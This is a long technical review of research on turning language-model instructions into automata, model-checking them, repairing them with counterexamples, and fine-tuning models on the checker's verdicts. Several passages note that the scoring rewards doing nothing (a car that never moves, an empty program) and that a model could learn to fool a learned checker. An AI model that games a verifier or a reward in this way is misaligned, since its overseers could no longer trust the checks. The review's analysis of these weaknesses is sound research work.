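| Left turn | green arrow, then no oncoming car | turns left | the arrow is out and a car has arrived |
| Jackal | a pedestrian, so it stopped | drives | nothing, or another pedestrian has arrived |
| Backpack | the backpack is in the room | asks for help | somebody has taken it |

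A pedestrian makes the same mistake by seeing a green light, looking both ways, and stepping out after the light has turned red. Instructions in ordinary language can easily lead to this mistake, because people write "check for cars, then check for pedestrians, then turn" and expect the reader to keep watching for cars. GLM2FSA turns each clause into a separate state, so the controller doesn't check for cars again before turning. The usual fix is to recheck every condition in the step that relies on it.

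A real machine reads its sensors, computes and then moves, and the world can change in between. The 2023 product automaton leaves out this delay by putting the reading and the action in the same step. In the 2024 definition, the action comes one step after the reading, and the "next" operator in the Jackal's requirement allows for this delay. The program that passes may therefore be driving when a pedestrian has just stepped out, provided that the way was clear at its last sensor reading.

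The backpack requirement has no "next" operator. Under the definitions in the October 2024 version of the paper, this matters for the second backpack program, which checks for both the person and the backpack immediately before each question. The robot can see both, and the person can then leave the room in the same step as the robot asks its question. In that case the printed formula fails, although Yang and colleagues report that this program passes. Their verdict would be right if the formula contained a "next", or if the product automaton paired the action with the earlier reading. Either way, the difference between the two programs is important, because the second relies on a check that is one step old and the first on a check that can be any age. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide how old a check can be before it counts as outdated.

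A check can also stop being valid when one program follows another. Yang and colleagues want to combine short verified programs into long drives without checking each whole drive. Their theorem is that the combination satisfies a safety requirement if each program satisfies it and the step from one program to the next never completes a bad prefix. The second condition holds for the Jackal because every program starts in a state where the robot performs no action.

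However, the theorem does not hold for all safety requirements. One counterexample is the requirement that the robot ask for help at most once, □(*ask* → ○□¬*ask*). Two programs that each ask once in the middle both satisfy it, and the step between them contains no question, but the combined program asks twice. The proof covers the first program up to the join and then the second program by itself, so it does not rule out violations that need an event from each. This problem does not affect the paper's seven requirements, because each involves at most two consecutive steps.

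### All runs and spot tests

A test that sets up a scene and then leaves it unchanged would not have found these faults. The right turn has eight such scenes, since the light can be green or not, and a car from the left and a pedestrian at the right can each be present or absent. The controller passes in all eight because it turns only if the light is green and there is no car or pedestrian, and in a fixed scene whatever was true in q₃ is still true in q₄. The backpack program also passes in all four of its fixed scenes. To find the faults, testers would have to change the scene at the right moment while the robot is working.

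The Jackal's first program, by contrast, fails in the first scene that contains a pedestrian who stays put. Yang and colleagues use it to argue that verification is necessary, but a single test with a person standing still in front of the robot would have revealed the fault. The backpack program supports their argument much better because, they say, experiments would hardly catch its fault.

Suppose now that the tests do change the scene. The right-turn controller needs five steps to reach the turn, and three propositions over five steps can take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different courses. The controller breaks the requirement at the fifth step if four things are true:

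- The light is green at the second step.
- No car is coming from the left at the fourth.
- A car is coming from the left at the fifth.
- No pedestrian is at the right at the fifth.

This is true of 2,048 courses, or one in sixteen. A tester who set each proposition by coin toss would have about an 86% chance of finding the fault within thirty trials.

A road that is clear at one moment is nearly always clear at the next, so the dangerous change from an empty road to an approaching car is rare in real traffic and in any realistic simulator. A model checker's search covers that transition if the environment model includes it, however unlikely it is.

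Somebody who knew what to look for could also have found the right-turn fault by inspection in a minute, contrary to what Yang and colleagues suggest. If every transition in the environment is possible, earlier observations don't limit what can be observed now, so a requirement such as □(*car from left* ∨ *pedestrian at right* → ¬*turn right*) can be decided without following any runs. It is enough to check whether the condition on every reachable transition that outputs *turn right* excludes both cars and pedestrians. The right-turn controller has one such transition, from q₄ to q₅, and its condition mentions only pedestrians.

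This shortcut is of little use in fine-tuning, where there are thousands of answers to grade. It also stops working when the environment model is pruned, because a controller may then safely rely on an old check if nothing in the model can make its result untrue, as with the stop sign. Finding out whether anything can do so requires a search through the runs.

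## Returning counterexamples to the language model as prompts

With GLM2FSA, Yang and colleagues tried two ways to change a controller that fails the check. A person can read the counterexample and write a new prompt for the language model, or a program can keep asking the model for more detailed steps until the controller passes. Newer systems turn the failure into a prompt without a person's help.

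### Repairs by hand

The first example is the controller from GPT-3's four steps for crossing at a traffic light. The requirement was

*traffic light* ∧ □◇(*green* ∧ ¬*car come*) → ◇*goal*.

If the pedestrian keeps getting safe moments to cross, with a green light and no car coming, she must reach her goal. The environment model determines when *goal* becomes true. The controller passed in the third round, after two repairs.

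In the first round, NuSMV returned a run that stays in the environment model's first state, p₀, forever. The pedestrian can leave p₀ only through the action *approach pedestrian crossing*, which GPT-3's steps did not include. The user typed "Refine the following steps with an action 'approach pedestrian crossing'" and added the four steps to the prompt. GPT-3 replaced "Locate the traffic light" with "Approach the pedestrian crossing" and left the other steps unchanged.

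The second counterexample went from p₀ through p₁ and p₃ to p₅ and stayed there. It resulted from the gap described earlier, which lets the pedestrian cross after the light has turned red. The user asked GPT-3 to ensure that the pedestrian crosses only under the conditions "traffic light turns green" and "no cars are coming". GPT-3 added "and the traffic light is green" to the last step, and the resulting controller passed.

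Only the second counterexample revealed a danger, which was crossing on red. The user could equally have solved the first problem by changing the environment model, since a pedestrian who has just located the traffic light may already be standing at the crossing. The requirement does not mention crossing on red. NuSMV found this fault because the environment model sends a pedestrian who crosses on red to p₅, where she can stay forever without reaching the goal. If the environment model had let her reach the other side, the same controller would have passed.

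The second example is restarting a modem and a router, with the environment model based on Spectrum's instructions. The requirement was ◇*goal*. GPT-3's seven steps left out two waits that are in Spectrum's procedure. After the first counterexample, the user typed "Revise the following steps to include 'wait two minutes' after 'plug in modem'". The next counterexample got two states further before ending in the same loop, and the user asked for another wait after "turn on router". The resulting nine steps satisfied the requirement.

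A person read the four counterexamples and wrote the four prompts. GPT-3 never received a counterexample, and each prompt named the missing action or condition, so GPT-3 only had to fit it into the list. The examples show that a counterexample can lead a person to a fault, but they are not evidence that a language model can work out a repair from one. In the router example, the user could have copied both waits from the environment model, which already contained Spectrum's procedure.

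### Expanding and pruning steps

The automatic method in GLM2FSA works as follows:

1. Ask the language model for substeps of every step and build a new controller from them.
2. Check the new controller. If it fails, expand the substeps in turn, up to a maximum number of layers that the user has chosen.
3. Once a controller passes, prune it. Starting with the deepest layer, replace one group of substeps with the original step and check again. Keep the shorter version if it passes, and restore the substeps if it doesn't.

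If no controller passes before the maximum, Yang and colleagues consider the task "unrepresentable by an automaton". This conclusion is too strong, since the failure could equally come from the language model's choice of substeps.

The language model receives only a request for more detail, without the counterexample or the requirement that failed. The method therefore suits failures caused by too little detail, as in the published example, which concerns crossing a road without a traffic light. The environment model requires the pedestrian to look left and right, but GPT-3's first step was to "look both ways". The substeps for this step included looking left and looking right, and the expanded controller passed. The method would be much less useful for the pedestrian who crosses on red, because her last step needs another condition, which GPT-3 would have to add by chance while describing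 how to walk across a road.

Expansion also introduced a mistake. In the new substeps, the pedestrian looks both ways again after reaching the other side, and the controller may then make her cross a second time. Pruning removed these substeps because the controller also passed without them, not because the model checker had found the mistake. The procedure prunes only controllers that have already passed, so crossing twice did not violate the requirement. Pruning can likewise remove a useful detail if neither the requirement nor the environment model depends on it.

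Smaller pieces can make verification easier. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies the plans of AI agents, splits a plan into sub-plans. This raised the number of plans that passed from 38 to 65 and reduced their median size from 11 states to 8. Expansion in GLM2FSA instead increases size, which is why it needs pruning.

### Returning the failure without a person

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole loop for robots whose surroundings stop behaving as the controller assumes. In one example, a factory robot is carrying a full cup to another area. Its controller assumes that a cup can become empty only on a table, but this one empties on the way. The robot must not take an empty cup into the area ahead, so it needs a new skill, such as driving back.

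OpenAI's o1-preview first describes the workspace and the existing controller in ordinary language, based on their formal definitions. It then proposes new skills. A parser checks their syntax, and a program called Slugs determines whether any controller could meet the requirements with these skills and the relaxed assumption. If none could, the proof is a counterstrategy, an automaton that describes how the environment can defeat every controller. A single bad run would not be enough proof, because a different controller might avoid it.

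The language model receives a sentence describing the problem instead of the counterstrategy itself. A program writes this sentence after searching the counterstrategy for dead ends, where the robot has no permitted move, and for loops in which the robot never achieves one of its goals. The sentence names the skill and the safety rule it breaks, or the goals the robot cannot achieve. For one proposal, the program wrote that a new skill broke the rule against the robot and a cone being in the same area.

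Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 broken assumptions, three times each, with at most five rounds of feedback. The full system succeeded in 35 of 36 runs (97.22%). Without feedback from the formal analysis, it could still retry but succeeded in 26 runs (72.22%). Without the descriptions in ordinary language, it succeeded in 20 (55.56%), so the descriptions made more difference than the feedback. The feedback also covers syntax errors, so counterstrategies may not account for all nine additional successes. In the smallest workspace, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average, while an older method without a language model took 144. The older method did not finish within 3,000 seconds in the three larger workspaces.

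*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents that define internet protocols. The longest of its 14 documents has 746,000 characters. GPT-5.1 goes through each document three times, to extract states, then transitions, then invariants. An invariant is a requirement on individual states, for example that a mail server in its transaction state has authenticated the client. GPT-5.1 can build the state machine only through a fixed set of operations, and a program rejects malformed operations before they take effect. A template then converts the result into TLA+, the input language of the model checker TLC.

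If TLC finds an error, GPT-5.1 receives the counterexample together with the current state machine, the invariants and the relevant passages of the RFC. It has up to three rounds to repair the model. It can also report that the error is in the RFC, which ends the loop.

A faulty RFC should therefore fail. Ding and colleagues tested each protocol in its original form and in two damaged versions. One lacked some of the server's responses, so the protocol would get stuck, and the other allowed a required step, such as authentication, to be skipped. With GPT-5.1, the system gave the expected result in 105 of 126 runs (83.3%). The rate fell to 61.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to 7.1% with Qwen3-235B, largely because Qwen produced malformed operations.

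Without iterative refinement, GPT-5.1 gave the expected result in only 13 of 42 runs (31.0%). This result does not isolate the effect of counterexamples, because removing refinement also removes several repairs made before TLC starts.

A repair can change the requirement instead of the state machine. For SMTP, the protocol for sending email, GPT-5.1 had written an invariant that the client and server must finish at the same moment. TLC returned a run in which one side had finished while the closing message was still on its way to the other. GPT-5.1 deleted the invariant, which was the right repair because the RFC allows this delay. Deleting a correct invariant, however, would let a faulty state machine pass.

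### Whether the counterexample itself helps

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) varied only the feedback. They wrote 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, and a solver checked whether each answer followed from the machine's formal requirements. If it did not, Claude had up to five more attempts. The experiment tested answers about a device's behaviour, not automata.

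| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct at first | Correct in the end | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Bare rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| Violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| Violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% | 97.1% |

The third row is slightly inconsistent, since a rise from 46.2% to 80.0% means that Claude repaired 62.9% of its wrong answers, but this does not affect the ranking. A rejection alone helped about as little as no feedback, while a counterexample let Claude repair all but one of its wrong answers.

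However, the version without feedback is a weak baseline. Hall and Eiers set the model's randomness to zero and started each attempt afresh, so five more attempts at the same prompt would mostly produce the same answer. The comparison between the last two rows does not have this problem, but Claude can copy required actions from the solver's counterexample. The counterexample is a state of the machine that meets all the requirements and contradicts Claude's answer, so it contains every action that the machine must take. If the alarm must sound and Claude's answer leaves it off, the alarm is on in the counterexample.

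The language model has to work out which condition is missing from a controller and where it belongs, because the counterexample does not contain the corrected transition. The gain from 80.0% to 98.5% may therefore be larger than it would be with automata.

An experiment on planning comes somewhat closer. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. Hill climbing, a simple search method, always moves to a state with a lower estimate and gets stuck if there is none. The functions must keep the search from getting stuck on the way to the goal. When a function fails, Gemini receives the state in which the search would get stuck, along with the estimates for that state and every possible next state.

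With this feedback, hill climbing solved 623.3 of 900 test tasks, averaged over three runs. In the comparison version, Gemini was told only which training task had failed and how many states the search had examined, and hill climbing solved 412.3. But Gemini wrote those functions for a different search method, which can go back and try another path. With that method, they solved 572.7 tasks, narrowing the gap from 211 tasks to about 51. The experiment changed both the feedback and the search method the functions were written for, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the counterexamples.

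Detailed messages also helped in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), where a language model plans for systems with several components and a synthesis program tries to produce the controls. With full feedback, the success rate was 76.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 81.4% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 87.9% for GPT-5. A version with simpler messages, sent to the same parts of the system, had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions, above only the one that never revised its plan.

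Inaccurate feedback can be worse than none. *GNNVerifier* (2026) uses a trained neural network instead of a model checker to find mistakes in plans. Replacing it with a simpler network that judges the parts of a plan largely in isolation made the corrected plans worse than the originals in several settings. A model checker does not make this kind of mistake, but it raises false alarms when the environment model contains impossible transitions. The language model may then ruin a good controller by trying to repair it.

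None of these experiments compares prompting a language model with the name of the requirement to prompting it with the counterexample on the same failed task automata. The counterexample plausibly helps, since it contains the order of events that leads to the failure, but its effect on automata is still unknown.

### How repair loops fail

Conventional programs that learn from counterexamples must propose a candidate that fits every earlier counterexample, so they never propose the same faulty candidate twice, and they eventually stop if the number of candidates is finite. A language model can ignore a counterexample or repeat an earlier mistake. Pereira and colleagues try to prevent this by including every earlier candidate function and its failure in the prompt. Their loop always found a function that passed on the training tasks, but for the puzzle Sokoban it needed nine candidates on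 average and once used all eleven allowed.

A repair can also break something that worked before, as in *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig, 2026). GPT-4o-mini described how a phone works, and a solver checked whether nine conditions followed from the description. The language model then received the failed conditions in ordinary language, without counterexamples.

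| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service found: become ready | holds | fails | holds |
| No service found: return to "on" | fails | holds | fails |
| Conversation over: take the first stored call | fails | fails | fails |
| "Start" while off: switch on | holds | holds | holds |
| "Stop" at any time: switch off | holds | fails | holds |
| On: search for service | fails | holds | fails |
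| Call while ready: become active | fails | holds | fails |
| Conversation over: send the voice output | fails | fails | fails |
| Second call while active: store it | fails | holds | fails |
| **Conditions that hold** | **3** | **5** | **3** |

The second round repaired four conditions and broke two, and the third round reversed all six changes. The prompt listed only the failed conditions, with a general instruction to keep the states and transitions that the phone needs. Also listing the conditions that already held might have prevented some of the damage. Vasa and colleagues limit such damage by keeping the result of the best round, here the second.

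More rounds would not have helped with the condition about voice output. Its formula is *a* → *o*, where the paper defines *a* as the phone being active and *o* as it being off. A correct description of a phone cannot satisfy this formula, so a loop that runs until all nine conditions hold would either never end or produce a wrong description.

Designers limit the number of correction rounds because nothing guarantees that a loop will end. The limit is three rounds in RFC2TLA+, five in INPROVF and ten in the planning experiment. The output may still fail the check when the loop reaches its limit. Vasa and colleagues select the version that meets the most conditions, but the final result is not always better than the original. They tested eight language models on 14 systems and counted the statecharts that could get stuck. After correction, the number fell for five models but rose from two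 to three for Mistral-7b-instruct.

Long loops also use many tokens, the units of text that language models process. For SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls, Ding and colleagues report an average of 29.4 million tokens for the original RFC. The version on which the loop gets stuck took 75.6 million, because the loop kept attempting repairs for a fault that was in the document.

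## Fine-tuning the language model on checking results

A repair loop corrects one answer without changing the language model, so the next user who asks about a right turn may get the same outdated check, and the loop has to use more tokens to correct it again. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that its first answer is more likely to pass. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of answers in which one satisfied more requirements than the other. In 2024, they trained one on programs that satisfied every requirement.

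### From verdicts to preference pairs

Yang and colleagues call the 2023 method DPO-AF, short for direct preference optimization via automated feedback. People supply the environment model, the requirements and a list of tasks, and the rest is automatic:

1. Sample m answers to each task from the language model.
2. Have the language model rewrite each answer in terms of the fixed propositions and actions, and build a controller from it with GLM2FSA.
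3. Check each controller against every requirement and count how many it satisfies.
4. Compare the answers to the same task two at a time, and mark the one with the higher count as better.
5. Train the language model on these preference pairs with DPO.

N tasks with m answers each give at most N·m(m−1)/2 pairs. As m increases, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of controllers to check. For example, 30 tasks with 15 answers each require checking 450 controllers but yield up to 3,150 pairs.

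Suppose the language model gives four answers to "turn right at the traffic light", with these counts out of fifteen:

| What the controller does | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|
| Checks for cars and pedestrians in the step in which it turns | 15 |
| Checks for cars but ignores pedestrians | 14 |
| Checks for cars, waits for pedestrians, turns without looking left again | 12 |
| Stops and never moves | 12 |

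Four answers make six pairs, one of which is a tie, leaving five preference pairs. In one of these, the controller that ignores pedestrians is preferred to the one that never moves. The counts are invented, but these faults would rank the same way under the fifteen driving requirements listed below.

DPO itself comes from a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Let x be the task, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The model in training assigns an answer the probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it π₀(y|x). The margin

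Δ = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β is a positive constant. Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 brings it down to about 0.31. A margin of 10 means that the odds of the better answer against the worse one have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

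The loss depends only on the relative shift in the two answers' probabilities. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, Δ is log 5, and the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. The size of the gap in step 4 also has no effect on the loss, because an answer that wins 15 to 14 produces the same kind of pair as one that wins 15 to 3.

When no environment model is available, Yang and colleagues suggest running the controllers in a simulator and preferring the answer whose runs satisfy the requirements more often.

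### The experiment with Llama 2

Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and collected about 3,000 preference pairs on driving tasks. They added the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each of the model's large parameter matrices, W, and trained only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

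They saved a copy of the model every 20 epochs (passes through the data). Each copy wrote instructions for various driving tasks, and the model checker counted how many of the fifteen requirements the resulting controllers satisfied. The share of requirements satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%, or from 9 to about 14.

It rose for validation tasks as well as for the tasks in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised good answers to particular prompts. But both sets of tasks used the same fifteen requirements, so the experiment does not show whether training would help with other requirements. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to the vocabulary and rules of driving, and regard it as useful because the method is meant for a single domain.

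In their slides, Yang and colleagues also report that the loss converged after 100 epochs and that "preference accuracy" came close to 100%. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. It confirms that DPO learned the ranking, but not that the ranking was good.

### A car that never moves

Judging a score of 14 out of 15 requires knowing what a useless controller would score. Yang and colleagues give no such baseline, so the last column below shows this report's own calculation, which applies their fifteen formulas to a controller that outputs *stop* at every step, in an environment where green lights and clear stop signs occur.

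| No. | Requirement | Always *stop* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After a pedestrian appears, the car eventually stops | holds |
| 2 | No left turn in front of an oncoming car without a green arrow | holds |
| 3 | No going straight unless the traffic light is green | holds |
| 4 | After a stop sign appears, the car eventually stops | holds |
| 5 | No right turn with a car from the left or a pedestrian at the right | holds |
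| 6 | At every step the car stops, goes straight or turns | holds |
| 7 | If a light or arrow is ever green, the car at some point does not stop | **fails** |
| 8 | Whenever the traffic light is not green, the car eventually stops | holds |
| 9 | No turn in either direction with a car from the left | holds |
| 10 | Whenever the traffic light is green, the car eventually does not stop | **fails** |
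| 11 | No right turn without a green light if a car comes from the left | holds |
| 12 | No left turn without a green arrow if a car comes from any side | holds |
| 13 | At a stop sign with no car from left or right, the car eventually does not stop | **fails** |
| 14 | No going straight with a pedestrian in front | holds |
| 15 | No right turn at a stop sign if a car comes from the left | holds |

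A car that never moves satisfies 12 of the 15 requirements, or 80%. That is three more requirements than the average controller satisfied before fine-tuning, and two thirds of the way from the 60% average before fine-tuning to the 90% average after it.

The baseline may have been even higher in the actual experiment. None of the environment models that Yang and colleagues print contains the proposition *stop sign*, not even the one for a junction with stop signs. Requirement 13 therefore holds vacuously in these models, and the stationary car satisfies 13 of the 15 requirements. In the roundabout model, which also has no traffic lights, it satisfies all 15.

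Most of the scale measures the absence of forbidden actions, so a language model can earn a good part of the score by doing less. The fine-tuned model did not learn to keep the car still, however. The car turns in both of the model's published answers, and a parked car cannot score 14 once lights and stop signs occur.

The same problem affects a second test. Yang and colleagues ran controllers in the driving simulator Carla and report the share of runs that satisfied each of the first five requirements. All five shares rose after fine-tuning, which they take as confirmation of the model checker's results. But a parked car satisfies requirements 1 to 5 in every run, so the increases could reflect more stopping rather than better driving. Requirements 7, 10 and 13 would have been more informative.

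If the environment model includes every possible transition, no controller can satisfy all fifteen requirements. In a run where the arrow is always green, the traffic light is never green, and a car is always coming from the left, requirement 3 rules out going straight and requirement 9 rules out turning. Under requirement 6, the controller must choose an action, so it has to stop at every step, which violates requirement 7. A perfect score is possible only if the environment model excludes such runs.

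### What the count discards

The count does not record which requirement failed. A controller that turns right into a pedestrian breaks only requirement 5, so it can still score 14. A right turn on red in front of a car from the left breaks three requirements (5, 9 and 11), and at a stop sign it breaks a fourth (15). This difference does not reflect how dangerous the two mistakes are. The count includes requirements 11 and 15 even though they follow logically from requirement 5, just as requirement 2 follows from requirement 12. A left turn into a pedestrian loses no points, because none of the fifteen requirements forbids it.

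So DPO-AF would train the language model to prefer a car that hits pedestrians when turning right over a car that stays still. Few engineers would want that ranking. One alternative is to compare the safety requirements first and use the liveness requirements only to break ties. But this would rank the stationary car above every dangerous one, so training would reward standing still unless some sampled answers were both safe and useful.

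The count also does not measure severity. A controller loses one point whether it fails in one rare run or in every run. The simulator version of DPO-AF captures this difference better because it uses the share of runs that satisfy a requirement, but it does not search exhaustively.

The counterexample is probably the most important information lost in fine-tuning with DPO, which receives only two texts and a label for the better one. If the texts differ in a single condition, the pair still shows where the fault is. But two independent samples usually differ in wording, number of steps and several conditions at once, so the language model has to learn from thousands of pairs which differences mattered.

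### The left turn before and after

Yang and colleagues print Llama 2's steps for turning left at a light with a green arrow. In shortened form, they are:

| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Approach the light | Approach the light and observe the arrow |
| Wait for the arrow to turn green | If the arrow is not green, stop |
| Wait for oncoming traffic to clear | If the arrow is green, turn left |
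| Turn left and proceed | |

The earlier controller fails requirement 12 and the later one reportedly satisfies all fifteen. Yet the later steps no longer mention oncoming traffic.

The earlier controller failed because of the outdated checks already described, and there were two ways to repair it. The controller could test for a green arrow and a clear road in the step in which it turns, or it could test only for the arrow. Requirements 2 and 12 apply only when the arrow is not green, so both repairs satisfy them in any environment model. The version that also checks the road cannot satisfy more requirements than the one that checks only the arrow, and if the two were compared as a pair, they would tie and provide no training signal.

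Requirement 9 alone depends on the environment. The careless controller satisfies it only because the printed model of this junction contains no cars from the left.

The contrast is greater in the NuSMV code in the same appendix. The earlier controller's module turns left only after a moment when the arrow is green, there are no cars on any of three sides and there are no pedestrians on either side, while the later controller's module checks only the arrow. One of the two sample requirements printed with the modules is that the car turn left infinitely often, which can only favour the controller with fewer conditions. The other refers to a variable that neither module declares, so NuSMV would reject it.

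A driver with a green arrow has the right of way, so the shorter instructions are legal. They are also easier to convert correctly, which was one of the aims. The right-turn steps changed similarly. Before fine-tuning, the car waited for a green light. Afterwards, it observed the light but turned whenever no car or pedestrian was in the way, whatever the light showed. The requirements permit a right turn on red, as most American states do, but most European countries do not.

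Two pairs of answers are too few to establish a trend, and another sample from the same model might have kept the missing checks. Still, the pairs are consistent with the scoring method, which gives no credit for precautions outside the requirements.

### Training only on programs that pass

The second method is simpler because it doesn't require ranking pairs of answers. In their 2024 paper on robot programs, Yang and colleagues ask the language model for several programs per task, convert each into an automaton with Exe2FSA, and discard any that fail a requirement. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining programs and their tasks, as if the programs were correct solutions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log π(y|x), which falls as the model becomes more likely to generate program y for task x.

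This avoids the odd trade-offs of the count, since a program that hits a pedestrian never enters the training data if any requirement forbids it. But a task contributes no training data if none of its sampled programs pass, whereas DPO-AF could still learn from the difference between a bad answer and a worse one.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, 100 training samples and three requirements for the Jackal, the outdoor robot from the earlier examples. Yang and colleagues then tested the result on an indoor robot and on Spot, a robot dog. These are all seven requirements:

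| Robot | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Jackal, outdoor | □(*pedestrian* → ○¬*publish velocity*) |
| | □(¬(*pedestrian* ∨ *car* ∨ ¬*stop sign*) → ○¬*stop*) |
| | □(*car* → ○¬*publish velocity*) |
| Jackal, indoor | □(¬(*person* ∧ *backpack*) → ¬*ask*) |
| Spot | □(*person* → ○¬*navigate*) |
| | □(¬*person* ∧ *target* → ○¬*navigate*) |
| | □(¬*target* → ○¬*signal*) |

The second formula is probably a misprint. As written, it forbids a robot that sees a stop sign on a clear road from stopping at the next step. Without the last "not" inside the brackets, it would forbid unnecessary stops, which makes more sense.

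Yang and colleagues report two gains from fine-tuning. On new driving tasks for the outdoor robot, the probability of satisfying the requirements rose by more than 50%, to nearly 100%. On the other two robots it rose by 30% on average, the only gain the abstract mentions. Neither passage makes clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. The untuned model's probability on the driving tasks was below 50% if they are percentage points, and at most about two thirds if they are relative. These numbers are from the October 2024 version of the paper, which Yang and colleagues revised in November 2025.

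The result for the other robots is based on 20 programs per task, so one program changes the rate by five percentage points. For a rate near one half, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is about 16 points. An average gain of 30 points over several requirements is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is quite uncertain. It is also unclear how new the indoor robot was to the model, because the text lists three requirements as the basis for training, while a figure caption also includes the backpack requirement.

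A more serious problem is that all seven requirements are prohibitions. An empty program satisfies them all because it never drives, stops, asks, navigates or signals. The stationary car at least lost three points under DPO-AF, but here a program that does nothing would enter the training data as a correct solution. The reported probabilities would be just as high for a model that had learned to return an empty file. Yang and colleagues did run verified programs successfully on real robots, so the language model evidently also writes programs that do something.

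With one worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini did about as well on the driving tasks as the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when nobody can supply such an example. However, their procedure begins by collecting programs that have passed the model checker, and any of these could serve as the example, so anyone who has the training data can try prompting first. Fine-tuning might still help where prompts have to be short or where one example does not cover the range of tasks, but Yang and colleagues did not test either case.

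### Verified programs in sequence

Because short programs are easier to verify and learn than long ones, Yang and colleagues want to train the language model to write safe short programs and then join those programs. According to their theorem, discussed earlier, the sequence is safe if each program is safe by itself and the join never completes a bad prefix. Safety of the individual programs is not enough, as shown by the earlier example of the robot that may ask for help only once, and rules about order provide other counterexamples.

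The requirement "after *b*, never *a*" can be written □(*b* → ○□¬*a*). In a kitchen, *b* could be cutting raw chicken and *a* touching the salad. The first program cuts the chicken, and the second opens the fridge (*c*) and then touches the salad. Each program passes by itself because the first never does *a* and the second never does *b*. The join is also harmless, because adding *b* followed by *c* to a good run introduces no *a*. Both conditions hold, but the combined run is *b*, *c*, *a*, which violates the requirement and contaminates the salad.

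The second program passed a check that started with a clean history, but in the combined run the chicken has already been cut.

The theorem does hold for the seven requirements in the table. Each of them forbids certain labels in a single step or certain combinations in two neighbouring steps, so a run breaks the requirement only if it contains a forbidden step or pair. Neither program contains one, because both have passed their own checks, and the condition on the join rules out a forbidden pair across it. The combined run therefore meets the requirement, and the same argument covers any number of programs in a row. The theorem does not extend to requirements that span three neighbouring steps. For example, the requirement that *a* must not occur exactly two steps after *b* fails in the kitchen as well.

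In the revised abstract, Yang and colleagues state the theorem for "any arbitrary combination" of verified programs, but it does not hold for all safety requirements. The gap can be fixed with fairly little extra computation. The kitchen requirement corresponds to an automaton with the states *No chicken yet*, *Chicken cut* and *Broken*. If the model checker examines the second program from *Chicken cut* as well as from *No chicken yet*, it finds the violation without building the combined program. The number of checks then grows with the number of states in the requirement's automaton, which is usually small, rather than with the length of the program sequence.

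### A learned checker

Both methods need a formula for every rule. *RepV*, a 2025 system from the same group at the University of Texas at Austin, is meant to check rules written in ordinary language, using a small network trained on a model checker's verdicts.

A language model called the interpreter reads a plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies, and explains why. A text encoder turns the plan and the explanation into a long list of numbers, which a small network, the projector, compresses into a point in a low-dimensional space. For the training plans, the rule has a corresponding formula, so the model checker can establish the correct verdict. The projector learns to place the points so that a straight boundary separates the interpreter's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. For a new rule without a formula, the position of the point indicates whether to trust the interpreter.

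The paper calls a plan "safe" if the interpreter and the model checker give the same verdict on it, which is easy to misunderstand. Even a plan to drive into a crowd counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly classifies it as a violation.

*RepV* reports over 90% accuracy in simulated driving, outdoor navigation, indoor navigation and flight. This is up to 15% better than the methods it was compared with, with fewer than 200,000 additional parameters. The system also uses the distance between the new point and the centre of the nearest cluster to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. The paper calls this estimate a probabilistic guarantee.

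These estimates guide the training of the language model that writes the plans. One variant fine-tunes the model on compliant plans with a high estimated probability, much like the second recipe above. The other ranks plans by that probability and trains the model on preferences, much like DPO-AF. Compliance rose by up to 15%, and training converged in less than half the time of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

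A learned checker accepts some noncompliant plans. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 plans comply and the checker classifies 90% of each group correctly. It then accepts 630 compliant plans and 30 noncompliant ones, so about one in 22 training examples trains the language model to produce noncompliant plans. Keeping only plans with a high estimated probability of compliance should reduce this share if the estimates are accurate.

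That proviso becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the estimates assume that new plans come from the same distribution as the calibration plans, and fine-tuning is meant to change that distribution. The language model may also learn to write plans that fall near the right cluster without being correct. A model checker doesn't have this problem, because its result for an automaton does not depend on where the automaton came from. Anyone who trains with a learned checker would therefore benefit from continuing to send a sample of new plans to the model checker and recalibrating on the results.

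### Older models and newer methods

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, so both fine-tuning experiments used models that are now several generations old. A current model may well start above 60%, leaving less to gain from fine-tuning. It may also make better use of an example or a counterexample in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini already matched its fine-tuned version with only one example in the prompt.

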